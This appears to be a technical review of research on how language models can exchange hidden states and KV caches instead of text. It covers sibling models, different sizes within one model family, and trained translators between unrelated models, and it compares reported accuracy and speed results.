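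Interlat, a third system that sends last-layer states, is sometimes grouped with these two, but its sender and receiver are different fine-tuned versions of one model rather than copies. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B as the sender and trained the base version to be the receiver. They also trained a small adapter to process the incoming states. The receiver then had to complete household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation.

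| What the receiver gets | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Hidden states for a plan, through the adapter | 70.5% |
| Hidden states for a different task's plan | 61.4% |
| No message | 62.1% |
| Hidden states, with no adapter | 4.1% |

A receiver trained on written plans completed 67.1% of the tasks, so the gain over text was modest. Sending the wrong plan worked no better than sending none, which suggests that the receiver used the content of the message. Without the adapter, sending hidden states worked far worse than sending no message, even though both models came from one base. This result doesn't show how much of the harm came from differences between the siblings and how much from the difference between a model's last layer and its input. A trained adapter could handle a larger difference than either of these. When Du, Wang and colleagues trained a Llama 3.1 8B receiver on states from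 Qwen, it completed 71.0% of the tasks, compared with 70.7% for states from its own sibling.

Inserting hidden states at the layer they came from avoids the mismatch between layers, but the receiver processes the question without the context until that layer. Shi, Chiesa and colleagues (2025), in *KVComm*, took the states of all the context tokens from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and placed them in front of the receiver's own states. This helped only with early layers, where the sender has done little processing. It probably failed at later layers because the receiver had already processed much of the question by then. Another method replaces the state of the receiver's last token with the sender's, which overwrites much of what the receiver has computed about the question. A KV cache avoids both problems because it lets every layer attend to the context without replacing the receiver's hidden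 states.

### Reusing a sibling's cache

A cache from a sibling fits the receiver less well. In *DroidSpeak*, a system presented at the NSDI conference in 2026, Liu, Huang and colleagues measured the difference across eight pairs of models, from versions of Phi-3.5-mini to versions of Llama 3.1 70B. Both models in each pair derive from the same foundation model. Some receivers descend directly from their sender, and others are its siblings.

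The researchers used six datasets. Three contain questions about long documents, one contains news articles to summarize, and two contain code to complete. Prompts were typically 7,000 to 15,000 tokens long. The researchers tested each pair of models on three datasets where the receiver scored higher than the sender, which makes the test demanding because the cache comes from the weaker model.

First, they gave the receiver the sender's entire cache for the prompt. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, most receivers' scores fell by more than half. The losses on the other datasets varied. Even so, the receivers generally did better with the sender's cache than the senders did on their own, so the receivers could still use the cache, and part of what they had learned in fine-tuning still worked on it.

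Liu and colleagues then reused the sender's cache for one layer at a time and had the receiver compute the rest. On average, this lowered the score by more than 10% for only 11% of layers, which would be three or four layers in a 32-layer model. These layers, which they call critical, differ between pairs of models but change little from one prompt to another. In one pair of Llama 3 8B siblings, reusing only layer 23's cache changed the score by more than half on many questions.

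### Recomputing a block of layers

Recomputing only the critical layers and reusing the rest left a large error. To recompute a layer's keys and values, the receiver needs the hidden states that enter that layer for the whole prompt. If it skipped the earlier layers, it doesn't have these states and must use the sender's. The sender's states differ from those the receiver would have computed, and the error carries through all the layers recomputed from them.

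In one pair of models, the critical layers were 16 to 18, 20, and 25 to 27, so the receiver had to borrow hidden states three times. Recomputing all twelve layers from 16 to 27, including five that were not critical, required borrowing only once and gave a much smaller error. DroidSpeak therefore recomputes one unbroken block of layers.

It chooses the block in advance for each pair of models. Using 50 HotpotQA prompts, it tries recomputing different blocks of adjacent layers and records the receiver's score for each. It then selects the smallest block that keeps the receiver's score within 5% of normal. For one pair with 32 layers, an 11-layer block met this standard.

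A model with 32 layers has 528 possible blocks, and testing them took 3.6 hours for that pair. Treating the layers in groups of two cut this to one hour with similar results. Blocks chosen with one dataset also worked on others, scoring on average within two points of blocks chosen with the test dataset and never more than four points away.

When a prompt arrives, the receiver first loads the sender's hidden states at the start of the block. For Llama 3.1 8B, these take up about 6% as much memory as the full cache. The receiver starts recomputing while the cache for the reused layers is still loading. If many requests are waiting, the system switches to the smallest block that still meets a set accuracy target.

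With DroidSpeak, receivers processed their prompts 1.7 to 3.1 times as fast (2.1 on average) as when they processed all the text themselves, with little or no loss of quality. In a test with a stream of requests, the servers could handle two to four times as many. DroidSpeak also scored 5% to 33% higher than CacheBlend, a method that recomputes selected tokens instead of layers, at a similar speed. This suggests that the mismatch between siblings depends more on the layer than on the token, although CacheBlend chooses its tokens using only the first layer.

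The experiment has no control pair of independently trained models with caches of the same shape, so it can't show how much of the receivers' remaining accuracy depends on shared ancestry. Liu and colleagues first describe DroidSpeak as suitable for any models with the same architecture, but later restrict it to models derived from the same foundation model and say it may fail even for some of those.

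### Sending only some of the layers

In KVComm, the sender model processes the source text and passes the keys and values from selected layers to the receiver model. The receiver never receives the text itself and recomputes nothing. In the other layers, it attends only to its own prompt. Shi and colleagues tested nine pairs of models, each consisting of either copies of one model or fine-tuned versions of one base model.

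To choose the layers, KVComm measures how much attention the question's tokens pay to the source text in each layer, averaged over all heads and tokens. It rescales this average to run from zero to one, which gives a score A for each layer. It then combines A with a bell curve that favours layers around a chosen depth μ:

score of layer l = α A(l) + (1 − α) exp(−(l − μ)² / 2σ²)

Here σ sets the width of the curve and α the weight given to attention. The method sends the layers with the highest scores. A single example was enough to choose layers that worked for a whole dataset.

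The table gives HotpotQA results for three pairs of sibling models. One pair, for example, is an uncensored version of Qwen2.5 7B and a reasoning model made from the same base. The scores range from zero to one and measure how much the receiver's answer overlaps with the correct one.

| Information the receiver gets | Llama 3.2 3B pair | Qwen2.5 7B pair | Falcon3 7B pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
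| Written messages from the sender | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Cache from 30% of layers | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| Cache from 50% of layers | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Cache from 70% of layers | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| The full text | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.76 |

At its best setting, KVComm recovered 84%, 70% and 76% of the difference between having only the question and having the full text. The written messages did worse partly because the sender had to guess which details would matter without knowing the question.

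These losses could arise because some layers are missing or because the layers that do arrive come from a different model. Shi and colleagues report similar trends for their other pairs, which include copies of the same model, so the missing layers may account for much of the loss. But the Falcon pair did worse with 70% of the layers than with 50%, which missing layers can't explain. Some of the added layers may have fitted the receiver poorly, or the extra material may have interfered with its processing.

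The receivers in DroidSpeak's first test lost more, even though they had a cache for every layer. Their cache covered the whole prompt, including the question, whereas a KVComm receiver processes the question itself. The models and prompts also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### Whether siblings are nearly interchangeable

When a model uses a sibling's cache for just one layer, it keeps at least 90% of its score for about nine in ten choices of layer. This doesn't mean that nine-tenths of the cache can be replaced at once, because small losses can accumulate. Replacing a layer that lowers the score by 2% counts as harmless, but if the losses from 28 such layers multiplied, only 57% of the score would remain. Real losses may not combine so simply, but in the 32-layer pair in DroidSpeak, the receiving model had to recompute about a third of its layers to stay within 5% of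 its normal score.

Fine-tuned versions of one model are only partly compatible when they exchange raw hidden states or caches, because scores can fall by more than half on tasks that depend heavily on the text. Shared pretraining does not guarantee lossless exchange, even between a model and a version fine-tuned directly from it.

### Training siblings to share a cache

Fine-tuned versions of one model can specialize without their caches diverging. Ordinary fine-tuning changes both the keys and values that a model stores and the way it uses them. *ICaRus* (Woo, Kil and colleagues, 2026) changes only how the model uses them. The frozen base model computes every key and value. A specialized model, made by adding a LoRA adapter to the base, computes its own queries and predicts the next token, but always attends to the base model's cache.

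During training, each example passes through both the frozen base and the specialized model, and only the adapter changes, so the specialized model learns to work with the cache it will later receive. All models trained this way have identical caches for the same text, including text that another specialized model wrote.

Woo and colleagues trained separate models for mathematics, programming and following instructions, once with ordinary LoRA and once with ICaRus. The table shows each model's percentage of correct answers on a test of the skill it was trained for.

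| Base model and test | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | ICaRus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | 25.9 | 69.7 | 67.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, programming | 36.6 | 48.2 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, graduate-level science | 16.7 | 27.3 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, school mathematics | 11.8 | 85.4 | 87.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, programming | 68.3 | 81.7 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, graduate-level science | 24.2 | 34.3 | 33.8 |

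Freezing the cache reduced accuracy little or not at all on these tests. The changes that ordinary fine-tuning makes to keys and values therefore seem largely unnecessary for these skills, even though those changes make one fine-tuned version's cache a poor fit for another.

ICaRus roughly doubles the arithmetic for each token generated, because both the base model and the specialized model must process it. This adds little delay because most of the time goes to reading weights and cache from memory, and the two models share almost all their weights and can run in parallel. Sharing the cache saves far more time than this adds. With eight specialized models working in turn on the same text, the system handled up to 3.8 times as many requests as one with separate caches. The 95th-percentile response time, which only the slowest 5% of requests exceed, was up to 11.1 times shorter.

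These models are compatible because their developers planned for it before fine-tuning. Models already fine-tuned from the same base in the ordinary way can't share the cache without new training. Every ICaRus model also starts from the same base that computes the cache. Woo and colleagues did not try to train a model from a different base to use that cache, so their results don't show whether an agreed cache format could replace a common base.

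## Passing caches between different sizes of one model family

Siblings have a common ancestor, but they also share a tokenizer, a design and nearly all their training data. Any of these could explain why they can partly use each other's caches. Different sizes within one model family help to separate these explanations because they usually share the tokenizer, the general design and most of the data, but not always weights. Passing caches between sizes could also save computation when a service moves a conversation from a cheap small model to a better large one, which otherwise has to process the whole conversation again.

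### Which sizes share weights

Mistral made all three sizes of Ministral 3 from one parent, the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.1. According to *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), the developers pruned the parent to 14 billion parameters and trained the pruned model by distillation from the parent. They then pruned the 14B model to make the 8B version, and pruned the 8B version to make the 3B version.

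The developers pruned layers and the least active feed-forward units. They also applied the same rotation to the residual stream throughout the network so that they could remove the directions that varied least. None of these steps changes the coordinates of the keys and values inside an attention head. Each new model therefore probably started with its parent's cache coordinates, though further training on one to three trillion tokens could have changed them.

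Llama's smaller models have a similar history. Meta reported pruning Llama 3.2 1B and 3B from Llama 3.1 8B, and *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) identifies, from the weights alone, which blocks of the 8B model they probably came from. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, detected the same relationship with a different test. They also trained four small models, one for each combination of two random seeds and two datasets. The embeddings matched significantly only between models with the same seed, whether or not the models were trained on the same data. Neither paper establishes how Llama 3.1 8B and 70B are related.

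*Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes the same three stages of pretraining for every size of Qwen3, on about 36 trillion tokens, after which the smaller models learned from the outputs of larger ones. Its account of pretraining doesn't specify whether any size was initialized with another's weights.

*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) reports a similarity score for attention weights that is close to 1 for models from the same base and at most 0.0084 for 27 unrelated pairs. Qwen3 4B and 8B scored 0.084, ten times the highest unrelated score, and Qwen3 8B and 14B scored 0.013. These scores hint that the different sizes share weights, but 0.084 is far too low to prove it, and Chen and colleagues don't draw that conclusion.

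### Translating a cache with a linear map

Heo and colleagues, at the chipmaker NVIDIA, built a translator that needs no gradient-based training. They ran both models on 500 web texts of 1,024 tokens each, kept every fourth token, and fitted the translator in four steps:

1. For each layer of the receiver, they ranked the sender's layers by how well each one alone predicted the receiver's keys and values, and kept the best few.
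2. They removed RoPE from the keys by rotating each one back by the angles for its position.
3. They used ridge regression to fit a separate linear map for each of the receiver's heads. Its input was the keys from all the heads in the chosen layers of the sender.
4. They applied the receiver's own RoPE to the predicted keys.

For a token at position p, the translated key is

k_receiver ≈ R_receiver(p) [W R_sender(p)⁻¹ k_sender + b]

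where R(p) is the RoPE rotation, k_sender contains the keys from the chosen layers, and W and b come from the regression. Values have no position encoding, so they need only the regression.

The main test passed caches from Qwen3 14B to Qwen3 32B. On average, the best single layer of the smaller model explained 56% of the variance in the larger model's keys and 32% in its values. Using eight layers raised these figures to 79% and 65%. The values were harder to predict either because their content differs more between the two models or because the relationship is less linear. A model has more freedom in how it arranges its values than its keys, but this doesn't explain the difference, because a linear map can undo any linear change of coordinates.

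Using several source layers mattered most. With one source layer and RoPE left in place, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 44.8% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely ending for a short passage, and from 91.0% to 0.4% on the GSM8K mathematics problems. Leaving RoPE in place with eight layers made almost no difference, because the tests were short. Heo and colleagues remove RoPE so that the map can also work at positions beyond the 1,024 used for fitting.

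The translator is linear, but it contains 1.07 billion fitted numbers. Qwen3 32B has 64 layers, each with eight groups of keys and values, so the translator needs 1,024 separate maps, one for the keys and one for the values in each group. Each map turns 8,192 numbers into 128. Fitting the maps took 52 minutes on eight high-end processors. Translating a cache of 32,768 tokens took 0.28 seconds, compared with 7 seconds for the larger model to process the text itself.

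The next table covers five tests: GSM8K, MMLU, HellaSwag, school science questions (ARC-Challenge) and questions about what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande). "Accuracy kept" is the receiver's accuracy with the translated cache as a percentage of its usual accuracy, averaged over the tests. The last three columns show average scores, and guessing would score about 25.

| Sender and receiver | Shared ancestry | Accuracy kept | Sender alone | Receiver with translated cache | Receiver alone |
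|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B to 32B | Undisclosed | 97.6% | 76.5 | 76.1 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3 8B to 32B | Undisclosed | 87.5% | 72.8 | 67.6 | 78.2 |
| Ministral 3 3B to 8B | Yes | 76.2% | 65.6 | 53.7 | 72.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B to 70B | Not established | 72.8% | 63.7 | 54.6 | 76.0 |
| Ministral 3 3B to 14B | Yes | 44.2% | 65.6 | 32.4 | 76.1 |
| Ministral 3 8B to 14B | Yes | 41.6% | 72.2 | 30.4 | 76.1 |

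In every pair, the larger model with a translated cache scored lower on average than the smaller model alone, so for a single question it would have been better to let the smaller model finish. The losses were greatest in mathematics. Llama 3.1 70B solved 14.8% of the GSM8K problems with the translated cache, compared with 56.1% for the 8B model and 81.1% for the 70B model working alone. But on HellaSwag, the 70B model scored 81.0% with the translated cache, slightly better than the 8B model's 79.3%.

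Switching can still make sense in a long conversation, where the larger model processes the later turns itself. Heo and colleagues tested this with the two larger Qwen3 models on conversations of about 15 turns. The gap between the receiver's usual score and its score with translated caches widened by only 1.7 points over the first ten turns.

### Why a good fit didn't guarantee a good result

The earlier finding that R² didn't predict how much accuracy a receiver kept has two likely causes. One is that R² counts errors in every direction equally, while attention doesn't. If translation adds an error ε to a key k, a query q gives the score

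q · (k + ε) = q · k + q · ε

An error in a key has no effect on the attention score if it is at right angles to the receiver's queries, however large it is, but a much smaller error along a direction the queries use can shift attention to the wrong token. Errors in the values matter most at the tokens that receive the most attention.

Heo and colleagues therefore compared the output of attention when it used the translated cache with its output when it used the receiver's own cache. Across 12 combinations of sender and receiver, the cosine similarity of these outputs had a correlation of 0.57 with how much HellaSwag accuracy was kept. This similarity is a better predictor than R², but it leaves much of the variation unexplained.

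The other cause is that a map can fit the calibration text well and fail on different text. On the HellaSwag questions, R² for the keys was −3.22 from Ministral 3 8B to 14B and −7.81 from 3B to 14B. A negative R² means the map did worse than always predicting the average key. But from 3B to 8B, the receiver kept 93% of its accuracy even though R² fell from 0.84 on the calibration text to −0.10 on HellaSwag.

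Heo and colleagues then replaced each linear map with a small neural network trained on the same text. The share of HellaSwag accuracy kept rose from 58.7% to 95.5% for 8B to 14B, and from 68.0% to 92.3% for 3B to 14B. The smaller models' caches evidently contained what the 14B model needed for this test, but in a form that the linear map couldn't translate reliably. It is unclear whether the neural network would also restore accuracy in mathematics, because HellaSwag is the one of the five tests where accuracy is easiest to keep.

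The two worst results therefore came from pairs of models with shared ancestry, and the worst of all came from a pruned model and the model it was pruned from. Shared ancestry clearly isn't enough for a linear map to work. It's also not clear that shared ancestry explains why the other pairs succeeded, since the best results came from Qwen3 models whose relationship is unknown.

These failures don't show that ancestry is useless, because pruning and a trillion or more tokens of further training change a model far more than ordinary fine-tuning does. Heo and colleagues also used the reasoning versions of Ministral 3, which *Ministral 3* describes as post-trained separately at each size. These versions predicted ordinary encyclopedia text extremely badly, so web text may have been a poor choice for fitting the maps. That can't be the whole explanation, because the map from 3B to 8B used the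 same kind of text and mostly worked. Both failures had the 14B model as the receiver, and nobody has found out what is different about it.

### Using another size's cache unchanged

Khare (2026), in *Think Before You Speak*, passed caches between Qwen3 models without translating them. This is possible for two pairs of models whose caches have the same shape. The 4B and 8B models both have 36 layers, the 0.6B and 1.7B models both have 28, and all four store eight groups of keys and values per layer. Both models in a pair read the same multiple-choice question, and then the receiver answered using the sender's cache instead of its own.

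Khare also blended the two caches:

cache = θ × sender's cache + (1 − θ) × receiver's cache

The table shows accuracy on ARC-Challenge, where guessing would give about 25%. The fifth column gives the best result from trying nine values of θ on the test questions. The last column uses the θ that worked best on 1,000 separate training questions.

| Sender and receiver | Receiver alone | Sender alone | Sender's cache only | Best blend on the test | Blend chosen beforehand |
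|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B to 4B | 87.0 | 91.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 (θ = 0.6) | 91.2 (θ = 0.7) |
| 4B to 8B | 91.2 | 87.0 | 39.2 | 91.7 (θ = 0.5) | 91.6 (θ = 0.3) |
| 1.7B to 0.6B | 52.7 | 73.9 | 24.4 | 61.1 (θ = 0.2) | 61.1 (θ = 0.2) |
| 0.6B to 1.7B | 73.9 | 52.7 | 23.7 | 74.7 (θ = 0.1) | 73.6 (θ = 0.2) |

The 4B model lost only 3.5 points when it answered from the 8B model's cache. If the two models were trained independently, such a match would be an extraordinary coincidence. Nothing would make independent training runs put the eight groups in the same order, and each of the 36 layers has 40,320 possible orders, even before counting differences in the coordinates within a head. The two smaller models are a useful control because they share a tokenizer, recipe and cache shape, yet their exchanged caches were no better than guessing. If the 4B and 8B models were nevertheless trained independently,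 they have raw compatibility without shared ancestry, and the weak claim is false.

The most likely explanation is that the 4B and 8B models share some trained weights, which fits the raised similarity between their weights. The Qwen team's account is harder to reconcile with this, because the team reports training every size on over 30 trillion tokens in the first stage alone, and developers usually prune a model to avoid training at that scale. The weights are public, so a more sensitive comparison of the attention heads could probably settle the question.

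Compatibility also depended on direction. The 8B model did much worse with the 4B model's cache, though its score of 39.2% was still above chance. Heo and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they used linear maps between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. The 70B model kept 94% of its HellaSwag accuracy with the 8B model's cache, while the 8B model kept only 37% with the 70B model's.

Blending brought its largest gain on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science. The 4B model's accuracy rose from 78.0% to 86.6% with θ = 0.5, above the 8B model's 85.0%. With θ chosen on the training questions, it reached 84.4%, just below the larger model. Blending requires both models to process the question, but it produced the first token up to 12 times as fast as having the sender write a hint. When the 4B model was the sender and the 8B model the receiver, the written hint gave better accuracy than blending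 on all four of Khare's tests.

It is harder to explain why a 20% share of the 1.7B model's cache helped the 0.6B model, which could not use the whole cache. The 0.6B model had already processed the question, so it didn't depend on the larger model for any facts. The added cache might have helped by slightly disturbing the smaller model's processing, correcting a bias such as favouring one answer letter. Blending in a cache from a different question would test this, but Khare didn't include that control.

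### Passing one hidden state between Llama models

In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, Ramesh and Li (2025) passed a single hidden state, which is much less than a cache. They replaced the receiver's last-token hidden state after layer 26 with the sender's from the same layer.

A single hidden state can carry a useful fact between two copies of one model. In the first test, one copy read, for example, that Alice was at the Acropolis, and the other had to say which country she was in. Llama 3.1 8B answered 2% of such questions correctly with no message, 77% with a written message from the first copy and 83% with a hidden state from the first copy. A single copy that read both the fact and the question answered 86% correctly.

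Ramesh and Li used Llama 3.2 3B as the sender and Llama 3.1 8B as the receiver. The two models have shared ancestry, though Ramesh and Li treat them only as members of one family. The smaller model's states have 3,072 numbers and the larger model's have 4,096, so the raw version overwrote the last 3,072 entries of the larger model's state and left the first 1,024 unchanged. A second version used a linear map fitted on 3,072 sentences. The table gives scores as percentages. In the text debate, each model revised its answer after reading the other's.

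| Test | 3B alone | 8B alone | Text debate | Raw hidden state | Mapped hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 79.4 | 83.9 | 80.2 | 84.6 | 86.8 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 58 | 60 | 75 | 64 | 66 |
| School psychology | 30 | 65 | 83 | 85 | 70 |
| Formal logic | 16 | 42 | 37 | 47 | 35 |
| College biology | 11 | 50 | 71 | 78 | 79 |
| Professional law | 0 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 45 |
| Public relations | 26 | 53 | 63 | 74 | 63 |

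The map helped on four tests and hurt on three. It was fitted on very few example sentences, only as many as there were weights to fit for each output. A map fitted on GSM8K's own training problems raised the mathematics score to 78%. Each test had only 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

These gains are weak evidence that the larger model used the content of the incoming state. Both models read the same question, so the receiver could have answered without that content. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. Guessing would give 25% on the four-option law questions, but the 3B model scored 0% and the 8B model 20%, probably because they often failed to answer in the expected form. In the examples that Ramesh and Li print, the receiver tends to reason in numbered steps after the replacement, and this change of style alone could raise such scores.

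The same problem affects their results for unrelated families. With no map, a hidden state from Qwen2.5 1.5B raised Llama 3.2 3B's GSM8K score from 58% to 75%, although Qwen alone scored 20%. Ramesh and Li suggest that the platonic representation hypothesis might explain such gains, but similar geometry wouldn't give two models the same coordinates. Unlike Zhang and Xin, who ran such controls on the Pythia models, they didn't try a random vector or a state from another question, so their results don't show that the improvement came from anything Qwen had computed about the question.

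## Trained translators between different models

The strong claim is false if a trained translator lets even one pair of models with no common ancestor exchange latent messages. Heo and colleagues fitted their maps with a formula that weights every number in the cache equally. Training a translator on the receiver's predictions avoids this problem because the translator learns to preserve whatever the receiver uses to predict the next token.

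### A cache space that several models share

*Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment*, from Google DeepMind, makes the most direct comparison between related and unrelated models. The researchers trained small models of the Gemma 2 design, with 100 to 400 million parameters, on English, Spanish and Russian web text. They then froze the models and gave each one two translators. "In" carries the model's cache into a shared space, and "Out" converts vectors from that space into the model's own cache format. A cache C from model i reaches model j as

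C_i→j = Out_j(In_i(C_i))

In_i mixes all the sender's layers into one long vector per token in the shared space, and Out_j rebuilds the receiver's layers from that vector, so the models can have different depths. Each translator is a small transformer, usually about a quarter the size of its model.

The researchers tried two losses. The reconstruction loss compares the translated cache with the one that the receiver computes from the same text:

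|C_i→j − C_j|²

The suffix loss measures how well the receiver predicts the rest of a text when a translated cache replaces its own cache for the beginning, usually the first 128 tokens:

−Σ log p_j(next token | C_i→j, the suffix so far)

A perfect reconstruction could only match the receiver's usual performance, and even small errors in the cache can cause large prediction errors. In a test on two models with different random seeds, adding the reconstruction loss raised the prediction loss from 3.41 to between 3.50 and 3.63. The main experiments, which covered four groups of models, therefore used only the suffix loss.

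| Models | Shared ancestry | Result with translated caches |
|---|---|---|
| A middle and a final checkpoint of one 200M run | Yes | Better than with the models' own caches |
| Russian and Spanish models fine-tuned from the final checkpoint | Yes | Good translation; with enough data, a round trip could beat a model's own cache |
| Three 100M models with different random seeds | No | Close to or better than with the models' own caches |
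| A 100M and a 400M model | No | The smaller model improved |

Each translator trained for 50,000 steps, but the learning curves don't show how much extra training translators between unrelated models need, because the groups also differ in model size, training text and number of models. The three-seed experiment also used shorter texts. The Russian and Spanish curves can't be compared because each language has its own test set. The comparison within the first group is fair, and translating from the final checkpoint to the earlier one needed less data than the reverse. To isolate the effect of ancestry, researchers could branch copies of one model at different points in training, as Frankle and colleagues did, and count the steps each pair's translator needs.

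Even at the smallest batch size tested, the training used about 6.6 billion tokens (50,000 steps on 512-token texts). That is more than the roughly four billion needed to pretrain a 200M-parameter model, by the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

A separate test on two 200M models that differed only in random seed is more informative about the weak claim. The table gives each receiver's prediction loss.

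| Receiver | Its own cache | Other model's cache, unchanged | Linear map | Smallest translator | Largest translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 3.089 | 4.941 | 3.090 | 3.076 | 3.056 |
| Seed 2 | 3.117 | 3.967 | 3.110 | 3.110 | 3.076 |

Using the caches unchanged multiplied perplexity by 6.4 for one receiver and 2.3 for the other, so training on the same data with the same architecture did not make the caches compatible without translation. A linear map removed this increase in perplexity. The map had 269 million parameters because it passed through a shared space eight times as wide as the cache, but the extra width doesn't make a linear map more flexible. The parameter counts imply that each token's keys contain 2,048 numbers, so the matrices into and out of the shared space can be multiplied together to give a single 2,048 by 2,048 matrix for the keys and another for the values.

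A model's loss fell when its own cache was translated into the shared space and back, so the translators must have learned something useful about predicting text. A lower loss with another model's translated cache than with the receiver's own cache is therefore not evidence that the other model helped. The tables don't give the loss with no prefix or with a translated prefix from a different text, so it is hard to tell how much of the prefix's content the receiver used.

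The translators' performance also depended on the kind of cache they had trained on. The researchers translated soft prompts, which are sets of trained vectors that make a model perform a task, between two models with different seeds. Translators trained on ordinary text gave losses of 4.83 and 4.89, barely better than the 4.93 of a random soft prompt. After the translators trained further on about 5,800 example tasks, the prompts they translated performed almost as well as ones trained directly on the receiver.

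### Adding one model's cache to another's

In Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, the receiver keeps its own cache and a trained module called a fuser adds to it. Both models read the same question. For each token and layer, the fuser combines the sender's and receiver's keys and computes an update Δ, which it adds to the receiver's keys R:

R_new = R + g α Δ

Here α is a weight for each attention head, and g is a gate that is either 0 or 1 for the whole layer. A second fuser does the same for the values. Fu and colleagues pair the two models' layers from the last one backwards. If the tokenizers split a word differently, the fuser uses the sender's token that covers most of the receiver's token. They trained the fusers on 500,000 instruction-following examples and kept both models frozen.

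The next table shows results for Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver, averaged over four multiple-choice tests. On its own, it scored 37.0%.

| Sender | Sender alone | With sender's text | With sender's cache | Seconds per question, text | Seconds per question, cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 41.6% | 42.6% | 48.0% | 1.21 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.4% | 42.4% | 46.6% | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 2.6% | 45.8% | 48.8% | 5.69 | 0.40 |

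The second row pairs Llama with Qwen, which comes from a different developer, but it may be weaker evidence against the strong claim than it looks. Some of the gain may come from the fuser's training, which could teach the receiver to answer this type of question better whatever the sender contributes. Llama scored lower than the receiver, and the receiver's final score was almost the same with each of the three senders, although they were very different.

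Fusers are also large. The one for Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen3-0.6B has 478 million parameters and takes up 956 MB, nearly as much as either model. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) reduced this to 19 million parameters and 39 MB by compressing the keys and values of both models into 128 numbers per token and layer before computing the updates. Training took 4.5 hours on one high-end processor.

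The smaller adapter also worked better. Averaged over four multiple-choice tests, weighted by number of questions, the receiver scored 23.6% alone, 29.1% with the original fuser and 31.9% with the 39 MB version. A 13 MB version that updates only nine of the 28 layers reached 31.3%. On two of the tests, the receiver with the 39 MB version beat a hypothetical system that gets a question right whenever either model alone would. It therefore got some questions right that neither model did alone. Rossi and colleagues acknowledge that either a transfer of information or a shift in how the receiver chooses answers could explain this.

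Both methods require the two models to read the same text. Rossi and colleagues removed this requirement by summarizing the sender's whole cache in one key and one value per head, which the adapter combines with every token of the receiver's cache. They gave each model half the paragraphs for each HotpotQA question. The receiver's answer exactly matched the correct one for 25.3% of questions, compared with 20.5% when the sender sent text instead and 16.8% when the receiver read all the paragraphs. They had trained the adapter on HotpotQA, which may explain why it beat full access to the text. Both models were copies of Qwen3-0.6B, so the result isn't evidence for or against the strong claim.

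### Receivers that can't read the question

A receiver that has the question, as in Ramesh and Li's tests, could answer it without the message, so a higher score is weak evidence of transfer. If the receiver has only the message, a correct answer that it couldn't have guessed must depend on the message's content.

Chen and colleagues measured the difference with two copies of Qwen3-4B. When the receiver could read the school mathematics problems, it solved 91.7% of them with the full cache and 88.3% with only 10 of the cache's 288 parts. Ten parts chosen at random worked just as well. When it couldn't read the problems, its accuracy stayed low until it had more than 150 parts, and reached 83.4% with 250 and 88.0% with all 288.

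Their translator for different models therefore converts the whole cache. Like Heo and colleagues' maps, it converts keys without their RoPE, and each of the receiver's key-value groups has two small neural networks of its own, one for keys and one for values. For a sender's key k, the translated key is

k_new = γ [W₂ σ(W₁k + b₁) + b₂]

where σ is an activation function and γ is a learned weight between zero and one for that group. Chen and colleagues first trained the translator for 30,000 steps to reproduce the receiver's own cache. They then trained it for 2,000 steps on worked solutions to mathematics and science questions, hiding the question from the receiver half the time.

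Tests of the method used Mistral 7B as the sender and Qwen3-4B as the receiver. The models come from different developers, and nothing suggests that they share any weights. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

| Test | Question only | Question and Mistral's cache | Mistral's cache only | Mistral's text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.4 | 90.4 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 44.2 | 79.6 | 54.4 | 34.6 |
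| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 89.2 | 91.3 | 77.1 | 75.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 65.0 | 74.5 | 55.7 | 61.5 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 47.7 | 62.0 | 41.0 | 51.8 |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 88.0 | 83.8 | 73.0 | 74.6 |

The results in the fourth column refute the strong claim. The mathematics tests have no answer options, so Qwen could not have solved more than half the problems by guessing. Mistral had only read the problems and written nothing, so Qwen had to work out the solutions from the cache. The translator couldn't have solved them either, because it converts each token's vectors separately and never combines information from different tokens.

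This result complements the DeepMind experiment with different seeds. The DeepMind researchers know their models were independent because they trained them, but it is less certain how much content passed between the models. Content clearly passed between Mistral and Qwen, but the only evidence that they are independent is that they come from different developers.

The exchange lost considerable information. On five of the six tests, Qwen did worse with only Mistral's cache than when it read the question itself. The exception was MATH-500, probably because the translator had trained on worked algebra solutions. On the three tests not used in training, Mistral's text worked better than its cache.

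Among Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the receiver solved 82% to 91% of the school mathematics problems from the cache alone. The 4B and 8B models exchanged caches better than any pair that included the 14B model, in both directions and on all six tests. Khare's results suggest these two models may share weights, but their equal depth also makes them easier to match.

The Mistral pair scored lower than every Qwen3 pair on five of the six tests. The gap doesn't isolate the effect of ancestry, because Mistral also differs from Qwen in its tokenizer, training data and ability.

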